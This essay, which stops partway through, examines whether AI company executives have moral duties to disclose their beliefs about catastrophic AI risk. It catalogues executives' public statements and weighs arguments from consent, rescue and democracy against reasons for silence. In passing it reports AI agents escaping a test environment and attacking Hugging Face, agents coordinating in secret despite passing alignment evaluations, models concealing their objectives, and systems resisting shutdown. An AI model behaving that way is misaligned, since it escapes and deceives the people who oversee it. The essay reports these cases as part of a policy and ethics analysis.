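# Ethical and legal duties of AI executives to disclose their beliefs about catastrophic risk

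## What AI executives have said, and what a duty to disclose would cover

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. For more than ten years, some of their leaders have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, vast damage or human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at one in four.

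No single rule of American law determines whether the head of an AI company who privately expects a serious chance of catastrophe must say so, or to whom. A duty to disclose might come from ordinary morality, engineers' codes of ethics, the law of negligence or fraud, securities and corporate law, or statutes that require companies to report hazards. These sources cover different people and different kinds of statement. Executives have already said a good deal about catastrophic risk, and how much difference any of these duties would make depends on what they have said.

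### The public record

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has collected the leaders' statements by company. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a November 2026 lawsuit, quotes more statements by the defendants' own executives against them. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), a news report from a Washington conference, also includes some.

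| Date | Speaker and setting | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Musk, public remarks | AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" | Future of Life Institute |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman, later head of OpenAI, on his blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Irreplaceable Education Fund |
| July 2023 | Amodei, to Congress | AI could enable the creation of biological weapons within two to three years | Future of Life Institute |
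| September 2023 | Musk, to senators | The chance that AI kills everyone is "above zero" | Future of Life Institute |
| October 2023 | Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, to a newspaper | The world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change | Future of Life Institute |
| 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, on a podcast | Deception by AI belongs to the "longer-term theoretical risks" | Future of Life Institute |
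| 2024 | Musk, at a summit in Saudi Arabia | There is a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" | Future of Life Institute |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind, research paper | AI at or above the human level could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity" | Irreplaceable Education Fund |
| September 2025 | Amodei, at the conference | 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", 75% of "really, really well" | Axios |

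The closest thing to a joint admission dates from May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Future of Life Institute, these company leaders signed it:

- OpenAI: Altman, cofounder Wojciech Zaremba and board member Adam D'Angelo
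- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah
- Google DeepMind: Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim
- xAI: cofounders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu

The institute lists neither Musk nor anyone from Meta among the signers. The sentence discloses little about what the signers believe, since someone could sign it in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. It also did not commit them to any view about their own companies' products.

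Flat denials of catastrophic risk are rare in this record, and most come from Meta. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called the fear of extinction "complete B.S." in 2024. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, spoke of a "moral panic". Zuckerberg has been milder. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint quotes him listing the need for humanity to keep control of superhuman AI as one of the concerns the technology raises.

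### September 2026

Most people outside the field seem to have noticed all this only in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported both posts and a third by Samuel Marks, a colleague at Anthropic, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that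 AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Marks was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

Coxon's post, which drew more than 110 million views, got attention for its forecast, but another of its claims bears more directly on disclosure. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If that is accurate, what leaders tell the public differs from what they believe, and a duty to disclose would address that difference. The claim rests on the word of one former employee, whose post named no executive and described no particular conversation. Marks's remark is consistent with the claim but does not confirm it, because a senior person can be very worried and also open about it. Amodei's public estimate of 25% is, if anything, higher than Hubinger's figure, though the two men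 were estimating different things.

Some critics suspect instead that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen doubt this because they talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly spooked. The reporters' impression doesn't prove anyone's state of mind, but it is decent evidence that the fear is real among staff. If the critics are right about a particular executive, a duty to state one's real beliefs would require that executive to sound calmer.

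### Vague numbers, chosen audiences and changes of tone

AI leaders have mostly been open about the danger in public, despite the usual complaint that they hide it. A large part of the problem with their statements is vagueness. At the 2025 conference, the interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", insiders' slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A listener could not tell whether he meant extinction, a dictatorship or an engineered plague that kills millions, or by what year. In his 38-page essay of January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, he warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilization. The warning is serious, but it is hard to hold anyone to it.

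Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that "doom" covers several different paths, from people using AI to design biological weapons to systems that resist attempts to shut them down. It also suggests that inside a lab a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while everyone else hears it like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. Other warnings are conditional. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. He did not say there how likely he thinks it is that someone will. Hubinger's estimate is unusual because it gives an outcome, a deadline and a number (or at least a floor). A rule requiring specifics would presumably require something similar.

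What executives say about risk can also depend on their audience. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a podcast host in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios. At a summit of governments and companies in Paris that February, he said the biggest risk could be missing out. Someone who heard both statements would have a fair idea of his position, but few people follow both, and a minister who heard only the Paris speech would have missed his assessment of the underlying risk.

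Altman's statements have changed the most. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world, and that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to set up federal licensing. The Future of Life Institute records that by 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and writing that living through the coming transformation would feel "impressive but manageable".

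Sam Altman's statements showed the same swing between optimism and warning within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, a podcast aired in which Altman said superintelligence would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). On September 2 he said that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" (Allen, 2026, *Axios interview*). In the same interview he said that he didn't want to go "too doomer" and that things had gone quite well so far. Around then he also told Bloomberg TV that the industry had not done enough to communicate AI's potential benefits, according to *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Less than two weeks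 later he named two ways AI "could go very badly": loss of human control and the concentration of power in a few hands. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports no probability for either.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other. A person can expect a wonderful future and still see a real chance of ruin, and Amodei expressed both views in one answer. People also change their minds in response to new evidence, such as July's breach. But a customer or investor who heard only the optimistic statements would have a badly wrong picture of what Altman thinks.

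### Beliefs, test results and incidents

People who call for disclosure often don't distinguish between three kinds of information. A risk belief is a person's view of how likely or how bad a harm is. A test result is what someone found by measuring a model. An incident is an event that has happened.

Evaluation results can be reassuring even when an incident is alarming, as one account of the Hugging Face breach shows. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that the agents involved had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", yet had coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to find out. An executive's conclusion from the results and the incident together would be a belief, and two executives could reach different conclusions from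 the same file.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger also described current risks as low. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he cited Anthropic's own risk report on its present models and said the danger lay in future systems that can improve themselves. Even if Anthropic published every test it has ever run, the public would not learn what Hubinger, its head of alignment science, expects, because his fear concerns systems that nobody has built. Outlook Business reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on September 6 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed responsibly. No single log or score would reveal that view either, because it is a judgment about the state of a science.

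Beliefs are also harder to prove than results and incidents, which usually leave dated records that an investigator can demand and check. To show what somebody believed, an investigator needs emails, colleagues' testimony or the person's own words, and the belief may have been different a month earlier. A misreported test score is false whatever the executive believes, but an executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, without misstating the facts behind that estimate, is lying only if they don't believe it.

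### Silence, half-truth and denial

An executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% might say nothing about it, which lawyers call a pure omission. She might truthfully tell customers that the new model passed every safety test, but leave out that she thinks the tests cannot detect the danger she fears most. This is a half-truth, an accurate statement that misleads because of what it omits. Or she might announce that there is no realistic chance of catastrophe, which is a false denial. American law is generally hardest on the false denial and most forgiving of the pure omission.

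Pure omission is rare among the American companies because their leaders talk constantly. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, comes closer. He seldom speaks in public, and the government has instructed the company not to engage with the media without approval. LeCun's "complete B.S." is a denial, but nothing suggests that he privately thought otherwise, and a sincere denial is not a lie even if it proves mistaken. Most of the hard cases will be half-truths, such as when a leader describes the benefits to one audience and the dangers to another.

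### Whose duty, and to whom

An executive's belief is not automatically the company's, so Amodei's public number does not mean that Anthropic has one. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk at the October hearing. None of the four had named its chief executive as a witness. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, lists the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and policy staff from the other three. According to Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, the companies' witnesses talked about benefits to daily life and their focus on safety, weeks after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Two people who had left the industry did give odds: Coxon thought a loss of control more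 likely than not on the current path, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put an AI takeover at roughly one in three.

This could be evasion. It could also be innocent, because a large company may have no agreed estimate and a policy director cannot honestly testify to what the chief executive privately thinks. Either way, a duty that falls only on the company could leave the chief executive's own belief undisclosed.

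An executive could disclose a belief to the public, the product's users, investors, regulators and other officials, or the company's own board, and telling one of these audiences does not inform the rest. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reported that Altman and Amodei urged world leaders in September 2026 to act before AI outran human control. A speech to governments is a poor substitute for a briefing to directors, who can order the company to change course. Investors have their own document, the S-1, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public, and Anthropic has filed one.

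Anyone who claims that an executive has a duty to disclose should therefore be able to answer five questions:

1. **Who owes it?** The executive personally, the company, or both.
2. **To whom?** A duty to shareholders may give a bystander nothing to enforce.
3. **What triggers it?** Holding the belief might be enough. More often the trigger is something else, such as a sale of shares, an earlier misleading statement, a test result or an incident.
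4. **What must the person say?** Possible answers run from a probability with reasons, through a plain description of the hazard, to a mere correction of something said before.
5. **What follows a breach?** It could be damages, a fine, prison, the loss of a professional licence, or only other people's disapproval.

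## The moral argument for telling the public

In ordinary morality, holding a frightening belief might be enough to create a duty to share it. Amodei seems to accept such a duty. Axios quoted him in May 2025 as saying that AI's producers "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", although he was talking about lost jobs. He also told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he felt "obligated to warn about the risks", according to The Singju Post's transcript of the interview.

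Feeling obliged to tell the public doesn't prove that the obligation exists. There are four main arguments for such a duty, and they differ on who has to speak and what would excuse silence.

### Consent

1. Frontier developers expose almost everyone to a grave risk for the sake of the developers' own project.
2. Anyone who does that owes the other people a chance to refuse or object.
3. Nobody can refuse or object to a risk they don't know about.
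4. So leaders who believe the risk is grave must tell the people who bear it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström supports the second premise with a story about a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise for a ship. The driver asks whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so of course you say no.

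Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He notes that nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI model, that the possible benefits and losses are both vastly greater than in the taxi, and that the driver, unlike Altman, asked for consent. Häggström thinks all these differences make Altman's obligation to hold back stronger than the driver's. Whether the missing probability does so is debatable, since an unknown risk could be far below 1%. Häggström answers that developers should have to show that the risk is small. An executive who privately estimates the risk at 20% can't raise this objection.

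The taxi is also a poor model because every passenger can have a veto but eight billion people can't, as Häggström concedes. Informed consent in medicine includes the right to opt out, and extending that right to everyone would stop nearly every large project. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. He points out that if everyone's actual consent were necessary, you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, resulting in "a society of stalemates". He would allow a risk if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it. It is hard to see how anyone could show that person that the system is fair while hiding the size of the risk.

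I think the second premise holds only if it demands a chance to object, which is more modest than a veto. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that imposing a risk can wrong people even if no harm follows, when whoever imposes it has unchecked power over their safety. One of their cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where residents complained that Google had never asked whether they wanted to join its "beta test" of self-driving cars. In another, an office cleaner said she would have skipped her shift if she had known that she might be exposed to the coronavirus. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving such people a role in the decision, or at least an opportunity to contest it. They consider the objection that this would condemn playing frisbee in a park, which also puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. They reply that the benefits of ordinary activities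 often outweigh the complaint, but that reply is harder to defend when the risk is a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

The consent argument requires more than disclosure. A driver who announces the 1% risk while accelerating towards the bridge has been honest, but he still doesn't have anybody's permission. Häggström concludes that the companies should stop, so an executive who publishes a frank estimate but keeps building has not met his objection.

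### Rescue

1. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
2. A warning from a well-informed insider could help to prevent a catastrophe.
3. Giving the warning costs little compared with the lives at stake.
4. So the insider ought to warn.

The first premise comes from Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. The argument applies regardless of who caused the danger, so a junior employee who learned of it from a memo would have the same duty as the chief executive. Scientists have accepted a similar duty for their own profession. *World Scientists' Warning of a Climate Emergency*, by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, begins by declaring that scientists have a moral obligation to warn humanity clearly of any catastrophic threat, and more than 15,000 people have signed it.

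The rescue argument fails if the warning would be useless or if speaking would itself do serious harm. It is weaker if somebody else has already raised the alarm, because a second warning matters less than the first.

### Creating the risk

1. People who create a danger to others must do what they reasonably can to protect them, even at a cost that a bystander could refuse to pay.
2. Warning them is usually the least of these protections.
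3. Leaders of frontier developers help to create the danger they fear.
4. So they must warn, even when it is expensive.

A hiker who comes across a deep pit in a path should put up a warning sign if she can do it easily. The man who dug the pit must put one up even if it takes him all afternoon, and even if another hiker has probably warned people already. Hansson's work helps explain the difference. He writes that people take, run or impose risks, rather than risks simply existing. He observes that supporters of nuclear power stress how small the risks are, whereas opponents question the act of risking a calamity at all. AI executives often talk about catastrophic risk as if it were a natural event, which leaves out their part in creating it.

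In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders goes further than a duty to warn. He says nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and people without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision. They could hardly do this well without knowing what the insiders fear.

An executive might answer that if his company didn't build the technology, a rival would. Häggström lists this thought among the likely causes of the AI race and adds that explaining behaviour doesn't excuse it. The rival's existence is an especially poor excuse for silence, because the executive can describe the danger and keep competing.

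An AI executive has a stronger case for staying silent if he mainly fears a rival's work. He isn't creating that danger, so only the rescue argument, that people should help others who are in danger, gives him a reason to speak about it. His case is weaker if he fears systems that his own company hopes to build. Evan Hubinger's fear is about future systems, and a company working towards them is already partway through creating the danger.

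### Democracy

1. The public and its representatives should decide whether, and on what terms, anyone builds a technology that could kill them.
2. They can't decide well without knowing what the best-informed people believe.
3. The companies' leaders are among the best informed, partly because they see models before release.
4. So those leaders must say what they believe.

The philosopher Seth Lazar asks in *Lecture I* (2024) on what basis AI labs consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. Häggström thinks authorisation would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met. Voters need information about AI risk even if, as some people will argue, companies may build whatever the law allows without further authorisation, because voters still have to judge what the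 law should allow.

The third premise is easier to challenge because these leaders are also among the people with the most to gain. In his January 2026 essay, which Axios reported, Amodei wrote of "literally trillions of dollars per year" and called the prize a trap. The money could tempt leaders to play the danger down, and critics suspect some of them of playing it up. Voters should discount executives' estimates accordingly, but they have to hear the estimates first. Even a mistaken estimate shows how much danger the person in charge is willing to accept.

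### A number or the reasons?

People differ in how much risk they will tolerate, which is a good argument for disclosing a figure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept in return for AI's benefits. His own was 2%, according to Häggström. Someone with that limit would know that an executive's estimate of 20% exceeds it, but would learn very little from a warning of "serious risks".

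The figure needs a stated scope. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried a 2% risk of human extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half after 35 releases.

Nobody can check a probability stated without reasons. VandeHei and Allen took the September warnings seriously and still called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Reasons are easier to examine. Häggström recalls the physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They judged it very unlikely but cautioned in their report that their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", so readers knew where it was weak. In Axios's plane comparison, Boeing's head of safety also admits that the company doesn't know how to make its next generation of aircraft safe, which is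 arguably more useful to know than the odds.

I think the duty is first to disclose the reasons for a belief about catastrophic risk. An executive who has a numerical estimate of the risk and relies on it has a duty to disclose that too, but nobody has a duty to invent one for an interviewer.

### When others have spoken, or nobody can act

Outside experts have already published alarming estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from each of five risks even with pragmatic safeguards. The survey's list of risks includes unemployment and environmental harm, so "catastrophic" there covers far more than extinction. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable,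 and developers and governments the most responsible for addressing the risks.

A chief executive's warning does less to help rescue people if outsiders have already said the same things, but it still helps because he has seen systems that they haven't. The arguments from consent and risk creation are barely affected by what outsiders have said. The cleaner's employer couldn't have excused its silence by pointing to newspaper coverage of the virus, because she needed to know whether the virus was in the offices she cleaned.

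The moral argument for telling the public depends largely on whether the public can act on what it learns, and it can. One person can do almost nothing about a frontier developer, but legislatures can do a lot. Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. If the public could do nothing, a warning would rescue nobody, and the democratic argument would be much weaker. A person might still have a claim to know what others are doing to her life, but that is a weaker basis for a duty.

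### Lying, withholding and misleading

Most philosophers treat lying as worse than keeping quiet. Sissela Bok held that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. Thomas Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, holds that a liar must state something she believes is false, or at least doesn't believe is true. In his book *Lying and Deception*, he argues that lies breach trust and that deception usually harms people because they can't pursue their aims effectively on false beliefs. Someone who is told nothing can at least ask somebody else. A duty not to lie is also more practical than a duty to disclose everything, since anyone can go a lifetime without lying but nobody could tell everyone everything.

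James Mahon argues in *Secrets vs. Lies* that secrecy, like lying, needs a justification, though a weaker one. He distinguishes secrecy from reticence by whether the speaker believes the information is relevant to the conversation. A traveller who doesn't tell the stranger in the next seat about her inoperable tumour is only being reticent. But if I know of a new gallery you would love and don't mention it while we discuss how to spend a free afternoon, I am keeping a secret. I would want you to tell me if our positions were reversed, so I am treating you as less than my equal. On this view, an executive need not mention his belief about catastrophic risk in a chat about tennis, but a question about safety makes that belief relevant.

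Deceiving people without lying is usually considered worse than secrecy but less bad than lying. Mahon ranks it this way, although he notes that another philosopher, Jennifer Saul, considers misleading with the truth as bad as lying. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* gives the example of a doctor who knows that the early signs are bad but walks in looking cheerful and says, truthfully, that the final test results will arrive tomorrow. He hasn't lied, but he has deceived the patient. If executives "couch their phrasing", as Jacob Coxon alleged, to seem less afraid than they are, they are deceiving listeners in the same way.

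Silence can also mislead when people rely on someone to speak. Carson says that a tax adviser who keeps quiet about a legitimate exemption deceives her client. Mahon, reviewing Carson's book, doubted that the client's expectation proves the adviser meant to deceive. The public doesn't rely on AI executives in quite the same way, but it has more reason to rely on them if they regularly present themselves as the people who will warn of danger.

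### An interview question

An executive thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe. An interviewer asks whether the technology is safe.

| Reply | Consent | Rescue | Risk creation | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd say a one-in-five chance of catastrophe" | People can object, but still have no say | A real warning, better with reasons | Meets the duty to warn, though not any duty to reduce the danger | Voters learn what he believes |
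| "I won't answer that" | People lack what they need to object | Fails, unless others have warned them | Fails, whatever others have said | Voters learn only that he declined |
| "We take safety seriously" | People may see nothing to object to | May blunt other people's warnings | Fails, and may put people off their guard | Voters may count him among the unworried |
| "Yes" | Any acceptance rests on a falsehood | Works against rescue | Makes the danger he helped create worse | Puts a false belief into the debate |

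Amodei's 25% was roughly the first reply, and a sentence of reasons would have made it more useful.

If an executive refuses to give a television interviewer his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, he is keeping a secret in Mahon's sense. The refusal therefore needs a justification, and there may be one. He would not be keeping a secret if the interviewer and the whole audience already knew his estimate. Mahon calls that non-acknowledgment and finds nothing wrong with it in itself, but few television audiences know an executive's estimate.

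When an interviewer asks an executive about catastrophic risk, answering "We take safety seriously" is probably worse than refusing to answer, even though it sounds more cooperative and may be true. Viewers can tell from a refusal that there is something he would rather not discuss, whereas the reassurance encourages them to stop wondering. If he chose it for that effect, he has deceived them. If he said it out of habit, he has only been careless, but the viewers are no better informed.

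"Yes" is a lie if the executive understands the question to be about AI as a whole. He might tell himself that it was about the chatbot his company sells today, which he sincerely thinks is harmless, and that his 20% estimate is about future systems. Then he hasn't lied about the chatbot. But if he knew the interviewer was asking about AI in general, he has used a true answer to a narrower question to make the audience believe something he thinks is false.

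## Reasons that could justify silence

An executive who believes there is a serious chance of catastrophe and keeps quiet about it needs a justification. He might say that his estimate is guesswork, that the details are dangerous to share, or that people would panic. He might worry that a warning would sound like advertising, betray his colleagues, provoke government action against his company, or help people sue it. Most of these are decent reasons for leaving something out, but none excuses telling people there is nothing to worry about.

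### The publicity test

In *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Robert Fullinwider describes a test Bok proposed for excuses like these. Someone tempted to lie first asks himself whether he has a truthful alternative, what good and harm the lie would do, and how it would affect trust in general. Then he tests his reasons on other people, including "persons of all allegiances". He may lie only if a reasonable public would accept his reasons. Bok insists on the second step because people who want to lie easily convince themselves that the cause is good, while the people they lie to rarely agree.

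Bok designed the test for lies, but it also applies to silence. A company's silence passes if the company could publish its policy of keeping quiet, along with the real reasons, and expect the people who bear the risk to accept it.

A policy can pass a publicity test even if it keeps particular facts secret. Immanuel Kant's similar test applied to the rule behind an action, not to the action itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) illustrates the difference with a police raid on the mafia. The police have to keep the date secret, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids.

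Bok's question about truthful alternatives rules out false reassurance in nearly every case, because an executive can decline to answer. But if he says "it's safe" whenever he is calm and "no comment" whenever he is worried, his refusal reveals that he is worried. American agencies avoid this problem with a Glomar response, in which they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. An executive could likewise refuse every question about his risk estimate, whether or not he is worried, and keep the estimate secret without lying.

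The table gives a rough verdict on how much silence each reason can excuse.

| Reason for silence | Withholding a number | Withholding reasons | Withholding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is guesswork | Yes, unless he relies on it | No | No |
| The details are dangerous | No | Only the hazardous ones | Rarely, and for a limited time |
| People would panic or despair | No | No | For days at most, in an emergency |
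| It sounds like advertising | At a product launch, perhaps | No | No |
| Colleagues spoke in confidence | Theirs, but not his own | Whatever would identify them | No |
| The government would retaliate | In public, if the threat is real | In public, if the threat is real | Only if he tells someone else who can act |
| Plaintiffs would quote him | An improvised one | No | No |

### Guesswork

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best case against announcing a numerical estimate of the risk. Nothing similar to human extinction by AI has ever happened, so forecasters can't base an estimate on similar past events, as car insurers do. They also have no theory of AI from which to derive one. Astronomers have such a theory for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can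 extrapolate to large ones. That leaves AI forecasters with only their own judgment, and perhaps a good record of predicting other things.

A good forecasting record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that he never goes below 1%, so he overstates one-in-a-million risks by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of scoring better.

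Actual estimates also vary widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high number has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. An executive who has spent ten years in those circles and estimates the risk at 20% might reasonably distrust that estimate.

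But Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on these numbers, and accept that forecasts may help companies make decisions. An executive who uses his 20% to decide how much to spend on safety can tell the public that he does so and that the number is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. That is a reason for executives to explain their estimates more fully, even if the number itself is worthless.

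Executives who think nobody can estimate the risk can't honestly say that it is small. Saying that they don't know, that nobody does, and why this bothers them would be a good disclosure.

### Dangerous details

An executive might fear AI-designed plagues because his staff watched a model solve a particular problem in virology. Explaining that fear fully could help someone make a plague. Sometimes even revealing that a model can do something is hazardous, because rivals or terrorists then know it is worth trying.

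The danger of revealing how to cause a catastrophe is a strong reason for silence, but it covers very little. An executive can say "I think there is a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, and engineered diseases are a large part of it" without revealing any virology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company telling investors that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm" than the cyberattacks that have already happened, which discloses the concern without explaining how to cause the harm.

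A rule of withholding hazardous details easily passes the publicity test, since most people would be alarmed by a company that disclosed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of Glomar responses adds two conditions: the public must be able to discuss the permitted grounds for secrecy, and somebody must check that officials stick to them. For an AI company, this would mean publishing its rule and letting an outsider with the right clearance see what it left out. Otherwise, the company could hide embarrassing information by claiming it was too dangerous to explain.

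Total silence is harder to defend, but it can be right for a while. Security researchers who find a flaw in widely used software usually tell the maker first and the public once there is a fix. This practice depends on somebody working on the fix. An executive who thinks nobody knows how to solve a problem could wait indefinitely for a solution.

### Panic and fatalism

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that if we should judge actions by their results, it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He added that this opinion should stay fairly secret, because ordinary people would misapply it. An executive who follows Sidgwick would reason that disclosing a belief in a 20% chance of catastrophe would not help most people who heard it. Some would panic, others would stop saving, studying or having children, and a public that believed it was doomed would not press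 for safety rules.

The danger of despair deserves more serious attention than the danger of panic. Jacob Coxon's post had a huge audience, and its best-documented consequences were political: a city council hearing, a Senate briefing and a lot of argument about slowing down. Despair is harder to see, but there is surely some.

A person who hears only "20%" may well feel helpless, but an executive can remedy this by also saying which decisions would lower his estimate. Paul Christiano's warning, for example, was conditional on building superintelligence without better alignment, so people who heard it could demand better alignment first. In a genuine emergency, an executive could also hold back a warning for a few days while the authorities worked out what to tell people to do.

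A lasting policy of hiding the danger for people's own good fails the publicity test badly. If a company announced that it plays down the risk of extinction because it doubts that people could cope, nobody would be calmer, and nobody would believe its next reassurance. As the police raid shows, a policy isn't automatically wrong because it stops working once people know about it. But the police can publish their general rule and keep public support. The company's policy is already a general rule, to mislead people about mortal dangers whenever it thinks best, and it is hard to imagine who would agree to that.

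### Warnings as advertising

Some critics would prefer that executives talk less about catastrophe. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. The tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk up future disasters, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the people who built the technology can control it.

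Much of Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the AI companies' extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules those companies had designed in the United States.

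*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies spent a fortnight in June 2026 warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation. In the same fortnight, they released their most powerful models and filed confidentially to sell shares. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion and noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". A sincere executive might conclude from this that his warnings only raise the share price.

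Kayser-Bril makes a good case that the warnings were convenient, but people can profit from a warning and still believe it, and he thinks a secret plan is unlikely. Musk and Altman both called AI an existential threat years before either had a chatbot to sell.

An executive who worries about sounding like an advertisement can change the content of the warning. Saying "Our product is so powerful that it frightens us" flatters the product. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. Few companies would make that kind of admission to promote a product. Executives could also talk about discrimination and deepfakes in the same interview, which would answer much of Kayser-Bril's complaint.

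Quoting dramatic risk percentages at a product launch can look boastful, which is some reason to leave them out. But a general policy of silence would be odd, because it would leave the public uninformed to spare executives from looking boastful.

### Colleagues and the company

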